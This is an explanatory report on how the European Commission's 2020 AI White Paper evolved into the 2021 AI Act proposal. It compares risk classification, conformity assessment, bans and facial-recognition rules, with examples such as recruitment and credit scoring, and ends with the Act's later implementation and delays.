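The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, day 508 of von der Leyen's term. Its accompanying communication, *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes the bill as part of a package that resulted from "3 years of intense policymaking", beginning with the AI strategy of April 2018.

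In its memorandum, the European Commission wrote that the proposal "delivers on the political commitment by President von der Leyen", who had announced that the Commission "would put forward legislation for a coordinated European approach" to the human and ethical implications of AI. The Commission had left out the word "legislation" when it cited the same passage in the White Paper. It now included the word but still did not mention the 100 days. It presented the White Paper as having followed "on that announcement", which made the consultation and the proposal look like two stages of a single plan.

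## How much of the White Paper's plan survived in the proposal?

Most of the duties that the White Paper outlined for high-risk AI in February 2020 reappear in the draft law of April 2021, often under nearly the same headings. But the Commission replaced its method for deciding which AI counts as high-risk, dropped the voluntary label, and added a list of banned practices.

### The White Paper's plan

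The European Commission wanted binding rules only where much was at stake, so that they would not overburden small companies. The White Paper therefore proposed two tests, both of which an AI application would have to meet to count as high-risk.

One test was whether the AI was used in a sector where significant risks were likely. The law would list all such sectors, and the Commission gave healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples. The other test concerned what the AI did within that sector, and the Commission suggested looking at the effect on people, such as injury, death, serious damage, or a legal or similarly significant effect on their rights. A fault in a hospital's appointment system, for example, would not normally be serious enough to justify legislation, even though healthcare would probably be on the list.

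The White Paper would have treated some uses as high-risk in every sector. The Commission named recruitment and decisions affecting workers' rights, because they matter so much to individuals and EU law protects equality at work. It also named intrusive surveillance, including remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance in a public space by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. It said it might add other uses that affect consumers.

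For high-risk AI, the Commission listed six types of requirement:

- training data broad and representative enough to avoid dangerous situations and unlawful discrimination;
- records of the data and of how developers built and tested the system;
- information about the system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy;
- robustness and accuracy, including resistance to attacks;
- human oversight, for example by a person who approves each decision, reviews it afterwards or can stop the system;
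- special requirements for remote biometric identification.

Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, usually the developer for risks from design and the deployer for risks from use. Foreign companies offering AI in the EU would also have to comply. Before a high-risk system reached the market, it would need a conformity assessment to check that it met the legal requirements. The assessment could include inspecting the algorithm and training data, and member states could entrust it to independent organisations known as notified bodies.

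Developers of other AI could apply for a voluntary quality label, but its conditions would bind them once they opted in. National authorities would cooperate through a European structure with "maximum stakeholders participation".

The Centre for European Policy welcomed the risk-based approach because the consequences of AI depend on the application and the sector. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* called the two tests clear but doubted that they would work for complex cases. It used the Commission's own example of a hospital booking system, arguing that giving a patient the wrong priority could endanger that patient's life. This is a good objection because "appointment scheduling" can mean software that fills empty slots or software that decides who waits, and only the first is obviously harmless.

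### The two texts side by side

The table compares the White Paper with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021).

| Subject | White Paper (2020) | Proposal (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of high-risk AI | Risky sector plus risky use, with exceptions that are always high-risk | Certain regulated products and their safety components (Article 6(1)); listed uses in eight areas (Article 6(2), Annex III) |
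| Risk management | No separate requirement | Continuous process throughout the system's life (Article 9) |
| Data | Sufficiently broad and representative | "Relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" (Article 10) |
| Records | Data, programming, training and testing | Technical documentation (Article 11) and automatic logs (Article 12) |
| Information for users | Purpose, limits, expected accuracy | Detailed instructions for use (Article 13) |
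| Human oversight | Form depends on the use | People can understand, override and stop the system (Article 14) |
| Accuracy and robustness | Required throughout the system's life | Required, along with cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Check before sale | Conformity assessment, possibly by notified bodies | Conformity assessment, by the provider itself for most listed uses (Article 43) |
| Other AI | Voluntary quality label | Voluntary codes of conduct (Article 69) |
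| Notice to the public | When people are dealing with an AI system | Also for emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes (Article 52) |
| Authorities | Cooperation between national authorities | European Artificial Intelligence Board (Articles 56–58) and national authorities (Article 59) |
| Banned practices | None | Four (Article 5) |
| Public register | None | EU database of high-risk systems listed in Annex III (Articles 51 and 60) |
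| Fines | No amounts | Up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 71) |

Articles 10 to 15 closely follow the White Paper's list of requirements. The Commission traced these requirements to the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, so much of the list predates the White Paper. Some requirements became stricter in the proposal. Article 10, for example, requires data sets to be "free of errors and complete", which few large data sets literally are. A company that broke Article 10 would face the same maximum fine as one that used a banned practice.

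The definition of high risk changed much more. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. These laws cover machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, among other things. Article 6(2) adds the AI uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

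The areas still resemble the White Paper's sectors, but a company would check the list instead of judging for itself whether its product posed "significant risks". This gave companies the certainty that many respondents to the consultation had wanted, but made the law less flexible. Under Article 7, the Commission could add uses only within the eight areas, and only if they were at least as risky as those already listed. To cover a dangerous use in any other area, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law.

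The Commission retreated furthest on conformity assessment. Despite von der Leyen's talk of "tested and certified" AI, providers of listed systems in every area except biometrics would assess their own products under Article 43(2). They would then sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and enter the system in the public database. Even for remote biometric identification, Article 43(1) lets a provider skip outside assessment by a notified body if it has applied official technical standards, although the explanatory memorandum describes such assessment as the rule.

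The Commission argued that regulation was at an early stage, that the sector was very innovative, and that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop. It also had some support from the consultation, where more than half of those who gave an opinion on enforcement, especially business associations, favoured self-assessment combined with later checks by the authorities. Article 64 would give those authorities full access to the data sets and, where necessary, the source code. The Commission could also require outside assessment for more systems later (Article 43(6)). Still, a flawed system could be in use for some time before anyone independent examined it.

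The proposal also weakened the plan by replacing the label with codes of conduct. A company that chose the label would have accepted binding, enforceable conditions, whereas a code under Article 69 remains voluntary. In the White Paper, the Commission had meant the label to supplement binding rules, but in its summary of the options it considered a label only as an alternative to them and did not explain why it preferred codes.

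The proposal kept cooperation between national authorities through a new Board, made up of the heads of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor and chaired by the Commission. The Board "may invite" outside experts to its meetings, which is much less than the "maximum" participation the Commission had promised.

The most notable additions are the bans. Article 5 prohibits AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits the vulnerabilities of children or people with disabilities, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police. The Commission considered these practices contrary to EU values such as dignity, equality and democracy. Kayser-Bril had complained in 2020 that the Commission was not seriously considering bans, and Article 5 partly addresses that complaint. But the bans are narrow. Those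 on manipulation and exploitation apply only where physical or psychological harm is likely, so they would not cover a system that only tricked people out of their money. The ban on social scoring does not apply to private companies acting for themselves.

The White Paper already included a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, among its requirements for high-risk systems. Article 52 of the proposal extended this duty to all AI that interacts with people, whatever the risk, and added duties on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes.

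### Three examples

A hospital appointment scheduler is not high-risk under the White Paper because, although it is used in a high-risk sector, the use itself is not high-risk. An ordinary scheduler is not high-risk under the proposal either, because it is neither a regulated product nor a use listed in Annex III. Its maker could choose whether to follow a code of conduct.

Software that ranks patients by medical urgency might count as high-risk. If its maker intends it for a medical purpose, EU law classes it as a medical device, and Article 6(1) makes it high-risk if the device rules require an outside assessment. Annex III also lists systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services. The proposal addresses part of the Scottish Government's objection. But classification depends on the maker's intended purpose, so a booking tool sold for administration could fall outside the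 high-risk category even if its mistakes delayed urgent treatment.

A recruitment tool is high-risk under both texts, in the White Paper as one of the exceptions and in the proposal under point 4 of Annex III. The Commission classed such tools as high-risk in 2021 because they can affect people's careers and livelihoods, and can perpetuate discrimination against women, certain age groups, people with disabilities and ethnic minorities. The provider would have to examine its data for possible bias, document and log how the system works, and make sure that a recruiter could overrule it. Under the White Paper a notified body might have checked all this, but under the proposal the provider would do so itself.

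A **credit-scoring system** is the hardest of the three to place under the White Paper. Refusing someone a loan could easily count as a significant effect, but the Commission did not name finance among its examples of risky sectors. It did leave room for other sectors and for more exceptions affecting consumers, and its section on human oversight of high-risk AI used the automated refusal of a credit card as an illustration. The Commission seems to have regarded such systems as high-risk, though no rule in the paper clearly made them so.

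The proposal explicitly lists credit scoring as a high-risk use in point 5(b) of Annex III. The Commission reasoned that a credit score can determine access to housing, electricity and telephone services as well as to loans, and that scoring can discriminate. It exempted small providers that build a system for their own use, because their impact is limited and customers can go elsewhere. Banks would undergo the conformity assessment as part of their normal financial supervision. The rule covers only the scoring of people, whereas the White Paper's test for risky uses also counted significant effects on companies.

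### Facial recognition in public places

By 19 February 2020 the Commission had dropped the temporary ban on facial recognition that it had considered in the leaked draft of the White Paper. *High-risk AI*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, noted that the leaked draft's much-anticipated treatment of surveillance technology was missing from the final version. The Commission still classed remote biometric identification as always high-risk and pointed out that data protection law already prohibited it in principle, with limited exceptions. It also promised "a broad European debate" on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify using such identification in public places, which left even a complete ban possible.

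Part of that debate took place in the public consultation, and part in a closed webinar for experts. The Commission then proposed a permanent ban with exceptions. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of crime, including missing children;
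- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying suspects in serious crimes, from a list of 32 offences, that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

The police could use these exceptions only in countries that had passed a law allowing them. They would need permission from a court or an independent authority for each use, although in an emergency they could ask for it afterwards.

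The Commission explained that live identification can affect the private lives of a large part of the population, make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining protests. Its immediate effects also leave little chance to correct mistakes. The ban covers only law enforcement, although most of these reasons would also apply to cameras in a shopping centre. Private companies, other public authorities and police searching recorded footage would remain subject to data protection law and the high-risk requirements. For all these systems, Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

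The Commission thus went further than in the White Paper, where it had promised only a debate, but it did not propose a general moratorium. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on AI that recognises faces and other human features in publicly accessible spaces.

### What became of the legislation

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Parliament and the Council had added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and had lengthened the list of bans. Eight bans, including the one on live facial recognition by the police, have applied since February 2025. A ninth, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, has applied since December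 2026. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, still gives recruitment software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk AI. The Commission proposed the separate law on liability in September 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

The high-risk requirements, the core of the White Paper's plan, do not yet apply. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU delayed the requirements without fixing their real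 fault, which is that they demand too much of high-risk AI.
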